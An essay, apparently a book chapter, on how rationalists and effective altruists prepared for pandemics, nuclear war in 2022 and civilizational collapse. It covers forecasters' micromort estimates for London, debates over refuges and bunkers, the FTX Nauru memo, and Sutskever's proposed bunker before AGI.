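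The rationalists gave reasons and dates, so their warnings were not random. But the lists of people who had been right were compiled after the event. Alexander's list, which he took from Aaronson, named Srinivasan, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bill Gates, among others, but did not include what else they had warned about. Falkovich called COVID-19 the best test of rationalists against common sense "since Bitcoin", a comparison that pairs two successes and omits any failures in between. Judging these people's record fairly would require a list of everything they had worried about over ten or twenty years, and no one seems to have compiled one.

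Even so, preparing for the apocalypse soon went from a cliché in technology circles to a mark of good judgment, Bowles wrote in the *New York Times* article *I used to make fun of Silicon Valley preppers*. The preppers felt vindicated and were angry at a technology press that had still been mocking them in February, according to a Spanish edition of the article, *Apocalípticos expertos de Silicon Valley se reivindican*. In a comment on Falkovich's post, a LessWrong member called the outbreak partly a "test run" for a genuine existential risk, and expected to face similar odds again over nuclear war or a dangerously fast advance in AI. In March, Alexander had already compared people who saw no need to worry because the virus was still rare in America to those who dismissed superintelligence because it did not exist yet.

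The parallel applies to the mistake of waiting until a danger arrives but not to the forecast, because epidemiologists had past pandemics to learn from and could count new cases every day. Jezebel's *Everyone is a prepper now* observed that the pandemic had turned preppers into "certified prophets", although it was not clear exactly what they had got right. A month of food, a good mask and a job that people could do from home proved useful in 2020. The water and electricity stayed on, so the pandemic did not test the generators, guns and distant land that other technology workers had bought for a collapse.

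## Deciding whether to leave the city: nuclear risk in 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Vladimir Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Days later, he put Russia's deterrence forces, which include nuclear weapons, on high alert. Effective altruists and rationalists in London, San Francisco and New York began publicly asking each other whether to leave. Two years earlier they had been able to project the spread of coronavirus from case counts, but nobody had similar counts for projecting the risk of nuclear war.

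*Nuclear attack risk implications for personal decision-making*, posted that week, explains that its writer and a couple of friends were thinking of leaving the UK and mainland Europe to work from somewhere like Morocco, because the move would be cheap and easy to reverse. Another forum user had bought supplies and worked out when to head for the British countryside, but didn't know what probability to use, since 1 percent would mean leaving at once and 0.001 percent would mean not worrying at all.

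### From a war in Ukraine to ten hours of life

Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, had won the first two seasons of the CSET-Foretell forecasting competition. Between March 6 and 10, five members and three outside forecasters estimated a Londoner's chance of dying in a nuclear explosion within a month. Samotsvety (2022) divided the question into four steps, each assuming that the previous ones had happened.

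| Step | Estimate | Chance of getting this far, per million |
|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia exchange nuclear fire within the month | 0.067% | 670 |
| A nuclear weapon hits central London | 18% | 121 |
| An informed resident has not got out in time | 25% | 30 |
| Someone still there dies | 78% | 23.5 |

The product is 23.5 micromorts, which the group published as 24. Someone with 50 years left to live has 438,000 hours, so the expected loss is 0.0000235 × 438,000, or about 10 hours. For San Francisco and most other large cities, the group estimated 12 to 16 micromorts. It did not recommend leaving, because the disruption would probably outweigh the reduction in risk. At $10 per micromort, leaving London for a month was worth about $240, less than the price of a month's lodging in most places.

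The figure in the third step is only 25 percent because the forecasters assumed their readers would follow the news and leave when the danger grew. For someone determined to stay whatever happened, it would be 100 percent, and the total would rise to 94 micromorts, or 41 hours. The advice was therefore to stay for now and be ready to leave.

The result also depended on how the group combined its members' estimates, which ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts. The group dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds, which is less affected by one very high estimate than an ordinary average is. Including the two extremes would have lowered the combined estimate from 24 micromorts to 3.1.

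Readers could also confuse one step of the estimate with another. A list of press coverage kept by Sempere, one of the forecasters, quotes a CNN article saying the group put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike on London before February 2023 at 0.8 percent. That was the group's yearly figure for any nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia. Multiplying it by the 18 percent chance that such an exchange would include a strike on London gives 0.14 percent.

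### Scoblic's estimate

J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear specialist at the think tank New America, had worked on Senate approval of the New START arms control treaty. In a critique written with Rosenberg, he started one step earlier, with a 5 percent chance of conventional war between NATO and Russia within a year. He gave such a war a 25 percent chance of turning nuclear. Multiplied together, these give a 1.25 percent chance of nuclear war a year, or about 0.10 percent a month.

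| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% | 1.6 |
| London hit | 18% | 65% | 3.6 |
| Resident not out in time | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |
| Death if present | 78% | 78% | 1 |
| Total in micromorts | 24 | 370 | about 16 |
| Expected hours lost | 10 | 162 | about 16 |

Most of the gap comes from disagreement over whether the two sides could stop after using nuclear weapons. Samotsvety's 18 percent implies that they probably could. Scoblic replied that strategists had argued about this since the start of the Cold War with almost no data. London contains the political and military leaders whom Russian doctrine treats as targets. He also quoted General John Hyten, who commanded US nuclear forces, on how a yearly exercise always ended: "It ends bad. And bad meaning it ends with global nuclear war."

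Samotsvety had justified its low starting figure partly by citing new methods of de-escalation since the Cold War. Scoblic pointed out that the link it gave for this led to an article about the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which dates from 1963, and that most of the arms control treaties had since collapsed. He also expected jammed roads, because many Londoners would try to leave after a nuclear exchange on the Continent.

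The forecasters answered that their readers would leave well before that. This is a fair reply, and Scoblic accepted much of it, though he doubted that people would stay away for months. Using their 25 percent in his chain of probabilities lowers the result to 132 micromorts. They also argued that his baseline of 0.38 percent a year for US-Russian nuclear war was too high because it was an ordinary average of expert guesses. The geometric method gives 0.13 percent. Scoblic agreed that this would lower his estimate a little, but the objection is weaker than it seems, because he calculated his total from the 5 and 25 percent and did not use the baseline.

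The forecasters denied that the probability of escalation should be near 50 percent just because the question was hard. They argued that if there were four possible outcomes, such as an isolated accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe and escalation to London, someone who knew nothing would give each one 25 percent. Scoblic asked why anyone should divide the possibilities that way, since splitting "containment" into five kinds would make a strike on London look less likely. He was right, but his own estimate of 65 percent was also a judgment that no data could settle.

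Scoblic also disliked measuring nuclear war in lost hours. He thought it made the war sound like the time lost to a short daily nap, and that policymakers would either ignore such forecasts or take them as permission to relax. One reader replied that the hours were meant for a different purpose. The reader had used them to advise friends and relatives, who could ask themselves how many hours of life they would give up to avoid a month in a rented apartment.

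Scoblic's risk estimate was about sixteen times higher, but he reached almost the same decision. He lived a few blocks from the White House and was staying in his home because he expected conventional fighting before any nuclear attack, which would give warning. He said he would happily attend a conference in London.

### Doubts about multiplying guesses

A product of four guesses can be badly wrong even if no single guess is. If each guess is half the correct value, the product is 16 times too low. Scoblic's result shows the same effect, since no step differed by more than a factor of four.

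The possibility of a large error also affects the decision to leave. In the discussion under Samotsvety's March post, one forecaster thought there was about a 20 percent chance that the estimate was 10 times too low and a 5 percent chance that it was 100 times too low. A reader calculated that these chances would raise the expected risk to 7.75 times the original estimate (0.75 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.05 × 100). The expected loss would then be about 80 hours instead of 10, and leaving for a month starts to look sensible. The forecaster then lowered the two chances to about 10 and 0.5 percent, which roughly doubles the original estimate.

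The main reason for the cut was a limit on how far the risk during a crisis can exceed the average. One commenter had objected that the average understated the risk in March 2022, just as the yearly average understates the chance of a canceled flight during a snowstorm. Misha Yagudin, another of the forecasters, agreed, but argued that if a crisis this serious had at least a 10 percent chance of happening, the risk during it could be at most ten times the average, because otherwise the average itself would have to be higher. The argument is sound, but it limits only the multiple, and people also disagreed about the average.

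The forecasters offered to bet $15,000 against $1,000 that the true figure was not 100 times higher. People can bet on nuclear war if the one who doubts it will happen pays up front and is repaid with interest if the world survives. The commenter who had suggested the factor of 100 withdrew it but still thought a factor of 10 was reasonable.

### October 2022

By October, Ukraine was retaking territory and Russia had announced it was annexing part of the country. Samotsvety (2022) asked seven forecasters for a new chain of forecasts, starting with the use of nuclear weapons inside Ukraine.

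| Step | Within a month of the last step | Within a year of the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 5.3% | 16% |
| Nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 14% | 23% |
| All three | 0.02% | 0.36% |

With March's figures for escape and death, the monthly chain gives 37 micromorts, or 16 hours of expected life lost, spread over one to three months. WIRED reported about 40 micromorts. The post's guess was 2 to 300 hours, because the answer depended heavily on which inputs a reader chose.

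The first version of the post mistakenly gave 8.6 percent as the average probability of nuclear use within a month. A reader recalculated the average from the seven published answers and got 5.3 percent. The corrections cut the figure for London from 0.055 to 0.02 percent.

Another reader checked whether each forecaster's answers were consistent, and four of the seven failed at least two of three tests. One forecaster put the chance that nuclear use in Ukraine would spread within a year at 1 in 100,000, when the next lowest answer was about 1 in 66. The group's combined direct estimate of the chance of a strike on London in October was more than three times the result of multiplying the chain of probabilities, although the chain covered a longer period. The reader concluded that the mathematics was mainly filtering out careless answers. Nuño Sempere replied that the group had worked quickly,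 as in an emergency, and that dropping the extremes had removed the worst answers. He trusted the chain more than the direct estimate because people have little feel for probabilities below 1 percent.

Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, published a far higher estimate the same month, in *Why I think there's a one-in-six chance of an imminent global nuclear war*. He multiplied the probabilities of three steps, 30% × 80% × 70%, to get 16.8 percent. He gave a 30 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, reasoning that Putin could not survive defeat and that the West would not let Russia keep what it had annexed. If Russia did, he gave an 80 percent chance that NATO would respond with a non-nuclear strike on Russian forces, as its leaders had hinted. He put the chance of escalation from there to all-out war at 70 percent because he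 thought both sides were much better at escalating than at backing down.

Tegmark's probability for the first step is only about twice Samotsvety's yearly figure. His other two steps combine to 56 percent, while the group gave 9.6 percent for any spread beyond Ukraine, so they disagreed mainly about what would follow the first explosion. Scoblic had disagreed with the group on the same point in March. If Tegmark was right, and a major war was certain to include an attack on London, a resident who stayed throughout had a 13 percent chance of dying in the attack. But he also cited research suggesting that smoke from burning cities would then starve about 99 percent of Europeans, so a village in Kent would be little safer, and a distant southern island might be a better choice.

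### Agreeing in advance when to go

In October, Samotsvety advised leaving large cities if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller weapon designed for the battlefield, in Ukraine. This is a trigger, an event chosen in advance that would prompt departure. Once it has happened, the first step of the chain is certain. Based on the monthly figures, the chance of a strike on London is then 0.36 percent. With March's last two steps, the risk is about 700 micromorts, or an expected loss of nearly 13 days of life, which is enough to justify a good deal of inconvenience.

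The chance of escape also depends on the trigger for leaving. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Ukraine Post #8* puts the chance of being caught in the city at 25 percent for someone who leaves when NATO and Russia start a conventional war, but 70 percent for someone who waits for the first nuclear explosion, when the streets might be full of people trying to get out. He estimated the overall risk at about 100 micromorts for the next month, between Samotsvety's estimate and Scoblic's, and admitted that being so close to the middle made him a little suspicious of himself.

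*Nuclear Preparedness Guide*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested triggers for leaving, such as a conventional war between nuclear powers, the collapse of a nuclear-armed government, or threats from the leader of one. Putin had already made threats, so anyone using that last trigger would have left in February. Readers could also choose to leave when Ben Landau-Taylor did. He had written an evacuation guide and kept an email list to tell subscribers if he decided to go. No trigger helps if a war starts with a false alarm, because the missiles may be the first sign.

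Few people said what would make them return. One reader of the guide noticed that nothing short of the war ending would clearly show it was safe to go back. The October forecasts differed widely on how soon nuclear use in Ukraine would spread, if it spread within a year. Five of the seven forecasters put the chance that it would spread in the first month at 50 percent or more, while the other two put it below 10 percent. Anyone who believed those two would have had to stay away for many months.

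### What leaving costs, and who left

Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who in February 2020 had told readers to buy supplies, wrote in *Overreacting to current events can be very costly* that "a lot of effective altruists" had made plans to leave if Russia used a nuclear weapon. She expected them to overreact, as she thought they had to COVID-19. She knew nobody who had died of the virus, but she knew of a healthy young person who had died after avoiding medical care for fear of catching it. She predicted that after a nuclear strike in Ukraine, people would spend a lot of money, work badly over poor internet connections and watch the news obsessively.

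Piper's arithmetic is plausible for March. A person who works 160 hours a month and becomes 10 percent less productive loses 16 hours of work, more than the 10 hours of life at stake. Losing an hour of work is less bad than losing an hour of life, but effective altruists often valued their time mainly for the work they could do. With 13 days of life at stake, leaving is the better choice by the same comparison.

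Piper also argued that people should have been comparing leaving at once with leaving at a later sign of danger, and asking how much safer the early start would make them. A San Franciscan could get most of the benefit by going to Santa Rosa, about an hour north, instead of the mountains. One of her readers was troubled that many people were posting about leaving while almost nobody was discussing how to make nuclear war less likely or protect anyone else.

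People who wrote about planning to move are much easier to find than people who moved. Robert Wiblin, of the effective altruist careers organization 80,000 Hours, announced early in the war that he had decided to leave London for now. He thought the risk narrowly outweighed the small inconvenience to him. Others stayed but made plans. *War-prompted Disaster Planning* (Kaufman, 2022) describes how Jeff Kaufman studied fallout maps and weighed whether to leave the Boston area or shelter at home. A New Yorker without a car worried that it might take a day to get out by bus or plane. Mowshowitz planned to take his family into a subway tunnel if an alert came, but thought the danger was nowhere near high enough to justify giving up normal life.

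### After no strike

Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine during the year the October forecast covered, and nobody attacked London with one. This is almost no evidence of who was right in March, because both forecasts made a strike on London very unlikely. The chance that the month would pass without one was 99.99 percent on Samotsvety's figures and 99.93 percent on Scoblic's. If the risk had stayed at that level, London would have been hit on average once in about 690 years on Samotsvety's figures and once in about 120 on Scoblic's.

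The outcome counts slightly more against Tegmark than against Samotsvety. Tegmark gave about an 83 percent chance of no major war, while Samotsvety's yearly figures implied a more than 98 percent chance that nuclear conflict would not spread beyond Ukraine. A reader who had thought the two equally credible should now favor Samotsvety by about 54 to 46. The forecasts of nuclear use in Ukraine itself provide the best test, since the seven forecasters' yearly estimates ranged from 0.5 to 42 percent. Even there, a year without nuclear use favors the lowest forecaster over the highest by less than two to one.

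The lack of a strike also doesn't show that Wiblin was wrong to go or that the others were right to stay, since both decisions depended on what people could know at the time. Mowshowitz had written in advance that saying "I was right" afterward would be meaningless. Samotsvety's record on other questions is better evidence of its skill, but Scoblic doubted that success in forecasting ordinary events carries over to an event that has never happened.

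## Effective altruism's plans for refuges

In 2022, the people who thought about leaving London or San Francisco wanted to save themselves and their families, while other effective altruists were trying to build refuges that would keep humanity from dying out. Unlike a private retreat, such a refuge can succeed even if whoever paid for it dies, as long as enough people survive to have descendants and rebuild. Its designers therefore need to know how many survivors humanity would need to recover, and whether that many would survive without a refuge.

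### Hanson's argument

The economist Robin Hanson made an influential case for refuges in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), a draft that came out as a book chapter the following year. He started from statistics on the size of past disasters. For many kinds of disaster, the chance of one more severe than some level *s* in a given period follows a power law:

*P(S > s) = k ÷ s^α*

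Here *S* is the severity of the disaster, such as the number of deaths, and *k* reflects how common that kind of disaster is. The power *α* determines how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Small disasters cause most of the expected deaths if *α* is above 1, and the largest disasters do if it is below 1, because their rarity does not offset their size. The first column of figures below is Hanson's, and the other two follow from the formula.

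| Cause of death | *α* | How many times rarer an event ten times as deadly is | Expected deaths in each size range, compared with the range ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 25 | 0.4 times as many |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 3.8 | 2.6 times as many |
| Wars and earthquakes | 0.41 | 2.6 | 3.9 times as many |
| Whooping cough and measles | 0.26 | 1.8 | 5.5 times as many |

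If the pattern for wars also holds for the largest ones, most expected war deaths come from wars that kill a large share of humanity. Hanson thought the collapse of society in such a war would kill more people than the fighting. Cities need electricity, water, food and transport at the same time, and in a crisis people have less reason to keep their word, so even an honest judge might take a bribe to stay alive. In his example, only one in fifty people who survived the initial disaster would survive the collapse.

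He assumed that humanity could recover if 100 survivors lived close together, since groups of about 70 seem to have settled both Polynesia and the Americas. The survivors would start as hunter-gatherers, and their descendants could return to today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. If the survivors were scattered around the world, recovery might take thousands of them.

The chance of ending up with fewer than 100 people depends on how much individuals differ in their ability to survive. If they hardly differ, a disaster severe enough to kill almost everyone will usually kill everyone, and Hanson's figures for war give about a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year. But some people live far from any city, or are unusually healthy, or have large stores of food. To allow for this, Hanson calculated the number of deaths, *D*, from the severity *S* and the world population *T*:

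*1/D = 1/S + 1/T*

Deaths then approach the whole population but never reach it, and the yearly chance of leaving fewer than 100 survivors falls to 1 in 500,000. The two assumptions give results that differ by a factor of 500, and no data can show which is more accurate, because no recorded disaster has killed most of humanity.

Hanson thought refuges were worth considering only if people differ a lot, because otherwise a disaster is unlikely to leave humanity close to the minimum number of people it needs. If people do differ a lot, the chance that fewer than *s* people survive is proportional to *s^α*, so halving the minimum would cut the risk of extinction by a quarter. He suggested that stored sperm might provide enough genetic variety to reduce the minimum from 1,000 to 10, and wrote that this would be as good as making the disasters fifty times rarer. His formula gives a much smaller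 benefit, cutting the risk by a factor of about 6.6 (100^0.41).

He imagined the refuge as a set of secret, well-stocked rooms deep in a mine. A hundred people could not run an industrial economy, and their machines would soon break, so he proposed filling the rooms with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who would take turns living there to keep their skills fresh. Few programmers would have the skills to qualify. He also suggested selling tickets to a refuge and using the ticket market to forecast a catastrophe, according to Reason's *The Strangelove Solution to Human Extinction Prevention*. But the tickets would go to rich people who were worried about catastrophe, and they already had retreats.

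### What a refuge costs per life

A refuge is a very expensive way to save lives if only its residents are counted. Snyder-Beattie and Alley (2022) guessed in *Concrete biosecurity projects (some of which could be big)* that one bunker would cost $100 million to $300 million. Suppose that a refuge costs $200 million, lasts 20 years, and holds 100 people who would survive a disaster that killed everyone else. If the yearly chance of that disaster is Hanson's 1 in 500,000, the refuge saves an expected 0.0002 lives a year (100 ÷ 500,000) at a cost of $10 million a year, or $50 billion per life.

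If the survivors had 100 billion descendants, roughly as many people as have ever lived, the same refuge would make possible an expected 200,000 lives a year at $50 each, far less than the few thousand dollars that GiveWell's recommended charities need to save a life. Someone who thinks that never being born harms nobody would count only the first figure. The second figure also assumes that the refuge protects its occupants and that nobody outside it would have survived.

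### The disasters a refuge would help with

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had argued in his doctoral thesis that the far future is overwhelmingly important, but he doubted that refuges would do much to protect it. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe*, Beckstead (2015) pointed out that a refuge would help only if a global catastrophe happened, the people inside survived it, and they could then help civilization recover when the people outside could not. He examined the proposed catastrophes one by one.

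| Catastrophe | What a refuge would add, in Beckstead's judgment |
|---|---|
| Runaway AI, alien invasion, self-copying nanotechnology | Almost nothing, because the residents would die too |
| Earthquakes, hurricanes | Nothing, because enough people would survive outside |
| Climate change, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts | Little, because the damage would last too long |
| Pandemics engineered to kill everyone, cobalt bombs | Possibly the only survivors, though this is unlikely |
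| Food shortage after an asteroid, a supervolcano or a nuclear war | Possibly a hidden food store that nobody could seize |
| Social collapse after a war or pandemic | Possibly a group with food and skills that was already organized |

Hanson had included earthquakes among the disasters that might kill most people on Earth. Beckstead replied that rock breaks before it can store enough energy for an earthquake much above magnitude 9.6. An earthquake of about that size struck Chile in 1960 and was far from a global catastrophe. Hanson had therefore extended his power law to earthquakes that cannot happen. This is a serious mistake, but it does not refute his argument about wars and plagues, which have no known physical limit of this kind.

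Cobalt bombs are a weaker case for refuges than they first seem. These are nuclear weapons with a casing that would turn into radioactive cobalt, which takes more than five years to lose half its radioactivity. People in a deep shelter might outlast everyone else, but they could have to stay there for decades, and existing shelters have rarely held more than about a year's food. As far as the public record shows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb, and it would be hard to spread the cobalt evenly enough to kill everyone.

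In the last two cases in the table, a refuge would hold only a tiny share of the world's surviving people, food and tools. Beckstead thought its advantage might be that its residents already lived together and had a plan, while survivors elsewhere were scattered or fighting over grain. He thought this possibility deserved more study, but guessed that ordinary work on biosecurity, nuclear security and emergency food production would do more good.

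Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) were more hopeful. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, published in the same volume of *Futures*, they concluded that refuges showed much promise. They studied refuges whose residents could live without any contact with the Earth's surface. Residents could make food by chemical synthesis. An underground refuge would overheat unless it could get rid of waste heat, so they suggested piping the heat into rock or groundwater, or building inside a glacier. For a refuge in space, they proposed sharing the cost with scientific or commercial missions. These solutions mainly address whether residents would survive, rather than Beckstead's strongest doubts, which were about whether humanity would need refuges.

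### Submarines, islands and isolated peoples

Many people already live or work in places that would serve as refuges, though nobody planned them that way. Switzerland has enough shelter space for its whole population. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, with crews of over 100 that can stay underwater for more than 90 days. Those crews meet Hanson's minimum, but they were overwhelmingly male, because women had served on American submarines only since 2011. Survival International, a group that campaigns for tribal peoples, estimated that more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples preferred to be left alone. Beckstead found it hard to imagine a catastrophe that would kill all of them but spare the people in a refuge.

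He did see one weakness in relying on isolated peoples. If industrial civilization arose only because of an unusual scientific culture in Europe, the descendants of isolated peoples might never build another. Survivors from a well-stocked refuge might be more likely to do so.

Private bunkers and survivalist communities also count as refuges. Radius Engineering, a shelter company, estimated that 10,000 people had access to its products. Another company, Vivos, planned a store of sperm and eggs for repopulating the Earth. Both are commercial claims, but even a selfish retreat owner might help humanity recover, and each stocked retreat slightly reduces the need for a purpose-built refuge.

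Islands offer similar protection against a pandemic. Vaniver, in *Biodefense Shelters*, gives the example of the Pitcairn Islands in the Pacific, where mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled and had no contact with the outside world for 18 years. Ships now come about once a year, so if the world took six months to notice a deadly new disease, the islanders would have roughly an even chance of hearing about it before the next ship landed. But Pitcairn has fewer than 100 inhabitants, which is below Hanson's minimum. North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, has between 50 and 400 inhabitants, who violently resist visitors.

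An island is useful as a refuge only to people who are there when its border closes. A friend of Vaniver's had planned to go to New Zealand in a major crisis, but by the time he looked for a flight in 2020, the government had stopped letting people in. A founder with a lodge there could have had the same problem. For humanity's survival, though, an island is a good refuge because it can close its border early.

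### The attempt to build one

By the start of 2022, COVID-19 had made a worse pandemic easy to imagine, and effective altruism had more money than ever. That January, Snyder-Beattie and Alley included refuges in their list of large biosecurity projects. They proposed rotating teams through a bunker and testing everyone for all germs, so that some people would already be in quarantine whenever an outbreak began. They argued that if a settlement on Mars would protect humanity from disease, the same equipment on Earth would do almost as well for much less money. They had looked into the cost only briefly, and thought the next step was to found an organization that could handle construction and supplies.

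The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, opened in February. It had also suggested refuges as a project, according to *Fønix*, the announcement of an attempt to build a shelter against engineered pandemics. Beckstead, who had written the skeptical paper seven years earlier, worked for the Fund.

In April, Zhang and Karpur (2022) asked for volunteers in *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*. They gave three reasons for wanting a refuge. Scientists could develop vaccines and treatments there during a pandemic, a small group could preserve the knowledge needed to rebuild, and people with "important cosmopolitan values", such as impartial concern for others, could carry them into the new world. They gave most weight to the first and last reasons. Funders were "potentially interested", but the project had no chief executive, and its technical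 plan had only about 10 of the 40 pages the working group thought it needed.

One commenter was Matt Boyd, who studied islands as refuges. He recommended putting a bunker on an island, and using at least two islands because some of the best candidates, including Iceland and New Zealand, are volcanic. He had applied to FTX for money as well.

In June, *Apply to join SHELTER Weekend this August* (Becker, 2022) invited people to a retreat in Oxford to work out what a refuge would need and perhaps start an organization to build one. SHELTER stood for "Safe Haven to Evade Long-Term Extinction Risk". About 25 people met at Wytham Abbey, a manor house near the city. Early in the weekend, Vaniver asked who would live in a shelter or move their family into one, and nobody raised a hand.

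These people had a professional interest in shelters, or had at least thought about them. Their reluctance doesn't mean they doubted the danger. A refuge against pandemics protects people only if they move in before anyone knows a pandemic has begun, so residents have to give up their ordinary lives for a disaster that will probably never come, whereas a retreat owner can live normally until something goes wrong.

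The participants looked for ways to make this easier. If everyone spent one month a year in the shelter, they could keep their jobs and meet interesting people, but a proper quarantine would take up most of the month. Submarines would need spare parts from a supply chain that no longer existed. A cruise ship with crops on its deck would be worse than an island. They also considered settling Amish communities on islands, but thought the Amish would not accept a strict enough quarantine.

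Vaniver liked the idea that, in a country where both men and women have to do national service, some of them could spend it running a self-sufficient farm on a quarantined island. Their service would last about a year and a half anyway, which is long enough to make the initial quarantine worthwhile. Vaniver emailed a lobbyist about the idea and thinks it was probably forgotten when FTX collapsed.

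Janne Korhonen, a Finnish researcher who attended, wrote a 47-page report, *Sheltering humanity against x-risk* (2022), which concluded that shelters that could save even a small group from an otherwise total extinction were probably not feasible. He thought that "escape hatches" for the rich would make a catastrophe more likely, because powerful people who expected to survive would have less reason to prevent one. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect, and a billionaire might well doubt that a bunker would work. Korhonen preferred to strengthen whole societies, as Finland does with its civil defense. The two proposals with the most support at the weekend were to protect essential buildings, such as vaccine factories, and to help isolated communities keep out disease on their own terms.

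Vaniver later called the weekend a "successful failure", because the group investigated refuges, found they had little value, and mostly stopped spending money on them. Islands and isolated peoples already serve as refuges, so a new shelter would be worth far less than a first refuge.

The Future Fund had plenty of money for related work. By the end of June 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, of which 30, worth about $30 million, were for reducing biological risks and recovering from catastrophes. Examples in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) included $1.2 million for SecureBio, which works on early warning and protective equipment, and $140,000 for research on inactivating viruses with electromagnetic radiation. That November FTX collapsed, and the Fund's staff announced their departure in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*.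 This removed the most likely large funder of refuges, though many of the people who had studied refuges most closely had already lost interest.

### The Nauru memo

The public heard about effective altruist bunkers mainly through a lawsuit. On July 20, 2023, the managers of the bankrupt FTX sued Bankman-Fried and three other former executives in Delaware to recover money. Two sentences of the complaint describe a memo about buying Nauru, a Pacific island nation of more than 12,000 people, and building a bunker there. The bunker was meant to "ensure that most EAs [effective altruists] survive" if there were "some event where 50%-99.99% of people die". The plan also included drawing up "sensible regulation around human genetic enhancement" and building a laboratory for it on the island. The memo's writer added that there were probably other useful things to do with a sovereign country.

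Nobody has publicly identified the memo's writer. According to the complaint, Bankman-Fried's brother Gabriel and an officer of the FTX Foundation, the company's charity, "exchanged" it. Gabriel's lawyer told Schwartz (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried's brother included on FTX Foundation memo about buying an island*, that Gabriel had received a link to the memo by email but had not written, requested or forwarded it. Quartz reported that Sam Bankman-Fried himself had worked out how to buy the country, a claim that goes well beyond the complaint.

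The managers of FTX had a reason to choose embarrassing details, because they wanted to show that the foundation had wasted customers' money. But they had access to the company's files, and Gabriel's lawyer disputed his client's part in the memo without disputing that it existed. The complaint is therefore good evidence that someone connected with the foundation wrote the plan down. It doesn't indicate that anyone with the power to spend the money approved the plan, and nobody bought Nauru.

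The memo's range of death tolls makes the plan hard to defend as a way of saving humanity. If 50 percent of 8 billion people died, 4 billion would remain. If 99.99 percent died, 800,000 would remain, or 8,000 times Hanson's minimum. *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, judges extinction fairly unlikely even then. Humanity would probably survive without the bunker across the whole range, so the bunker would mainly affect who survived.

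Impartial concern for everyone gives effective altruists' lives no extra weight. The argument for refuges requires only that some people survive, and Hanson's reasoning would favor farmers. Someone could answer that saving effective altruists would benefit others because they would bring good values to the new society, which was one of the reasons Zhang and Karpur had given for building refuges. This argument is coherent, but it would justify saving a few dozen teachers and a library more easily than saving "most EAs". It also relies on effective altruists to judge how much the world needs effective altruists, which they are badly placed to do fairly.

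Effective altruists who discussed the case on their forum mostly disliked the plan. In *FTX Foundation wanted to buy the nation of Nauru to save EAs*, one called it "incredibly bad" and asked what would happen to the islanders and their elected government. The same person pointed out that a bunker doesn't require a whole country, and that reserving places for effective altruists would attract people who wanted a place more than they wanted to do good.

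Others objected to the headline. One thought the idea ridiculous but noted that the complaint did not show that Sam Bankman-Fried had even heard of it. Another replied that it was not so strange for the movement in those years. At an effective altruism conference in October 2021, the philosopher William MacAskill, who later advised the Future Fund, had said he was "totally serious" about buying coal mines to prepare for disaster, and had mentioned a sealed bunker as the most extreme option. A third commenter answered that people buy coal mines all the time, whereas there is no procedure for buying a country. The discussion shows that these members rejected the plan once it was public, but not what the foundation's staff thought when they first saw it.

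### From refuges to ordinary homes

Some people who had worked on refuges later turned to bioshelters, which are much cheaper than bunkers. Snyder-Beattie now leads the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy. A colleague on that team has since drawn up a list of urgent work, *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*. The projects include stockpiles of masks for essential workers, larger national food reserves, and instructions for turning a bedroom into a cleanroom with fans, filters and tape, but none is a dedicated refuge.

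The bedroom instructions are for germs that persist outdoors, where people might have to filter their air for months. Colleagues of the list's author had already cut levels of the hardest-to-filter particles about thirtyfold with only tape and towels. The goal is a thousandfold reduction that untrained families can maintain for at least a week. If the method works, it could protect millions of people where they live, without anyone having to decide whom to let in.

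This change of direction did not come from a loss of interest in pandemics. In 2022 Snyder-Beattie and Alley thought that AI might be 10 to 100 times more important than biosecurity for the long-term future. *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding*, a later update from the funder's staff, argues that biosecurity is now probably neglected compared with AI safety, and that AI will make dangerous germs easier to design.

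A reader of the ten projects suggested that people should not wait for governments to carry them out. They could buy a reusable mask and an air purifier and store food, which would be worth the money for their own sake. Each household that did so would also leave the world slightly better prepared, so on this view a sensible effective altruist might first contribute to humanity's survival by storing the same supplies as a prepper.

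## AI researchers who prepare for an AI catastrophe

Many AI researchers who prepare for a catastrophe expect it to come from the technology they are building, whereas the effective altruists who studied refuges wanted to protect humanity from disasters that other people might cause. In the best-known example, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was then its chief scientist, told his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals or surpasses people at almost all intellectual work.

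### Sutskever's bunker

Sutskever made the remark about a bunker to scientists on his team, and people who were present described it to Karen Hao for *Empire of AI*. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) retold the story in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, drawing on excerpts in The Atlantic. Sutskever reasoned that governments worldwide would want such a powerful technology, so the scientists who created it would need protection. He assured them that entering the bunker would be "optional". Neither he nor OpenAI responded to Fortune's request for comment.

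Sutskever's own reason was therefore a worry about what governments might do to get AGI, which is separate from a worry about what AGI itself might do. A fellow researcher who was present gave Hao a more religious interpretation. This person said Sutskever was one of a group who believed that AGI would bring about a "rapture", the moment when, in some Christian teaching, God takes believers up from the Earth.

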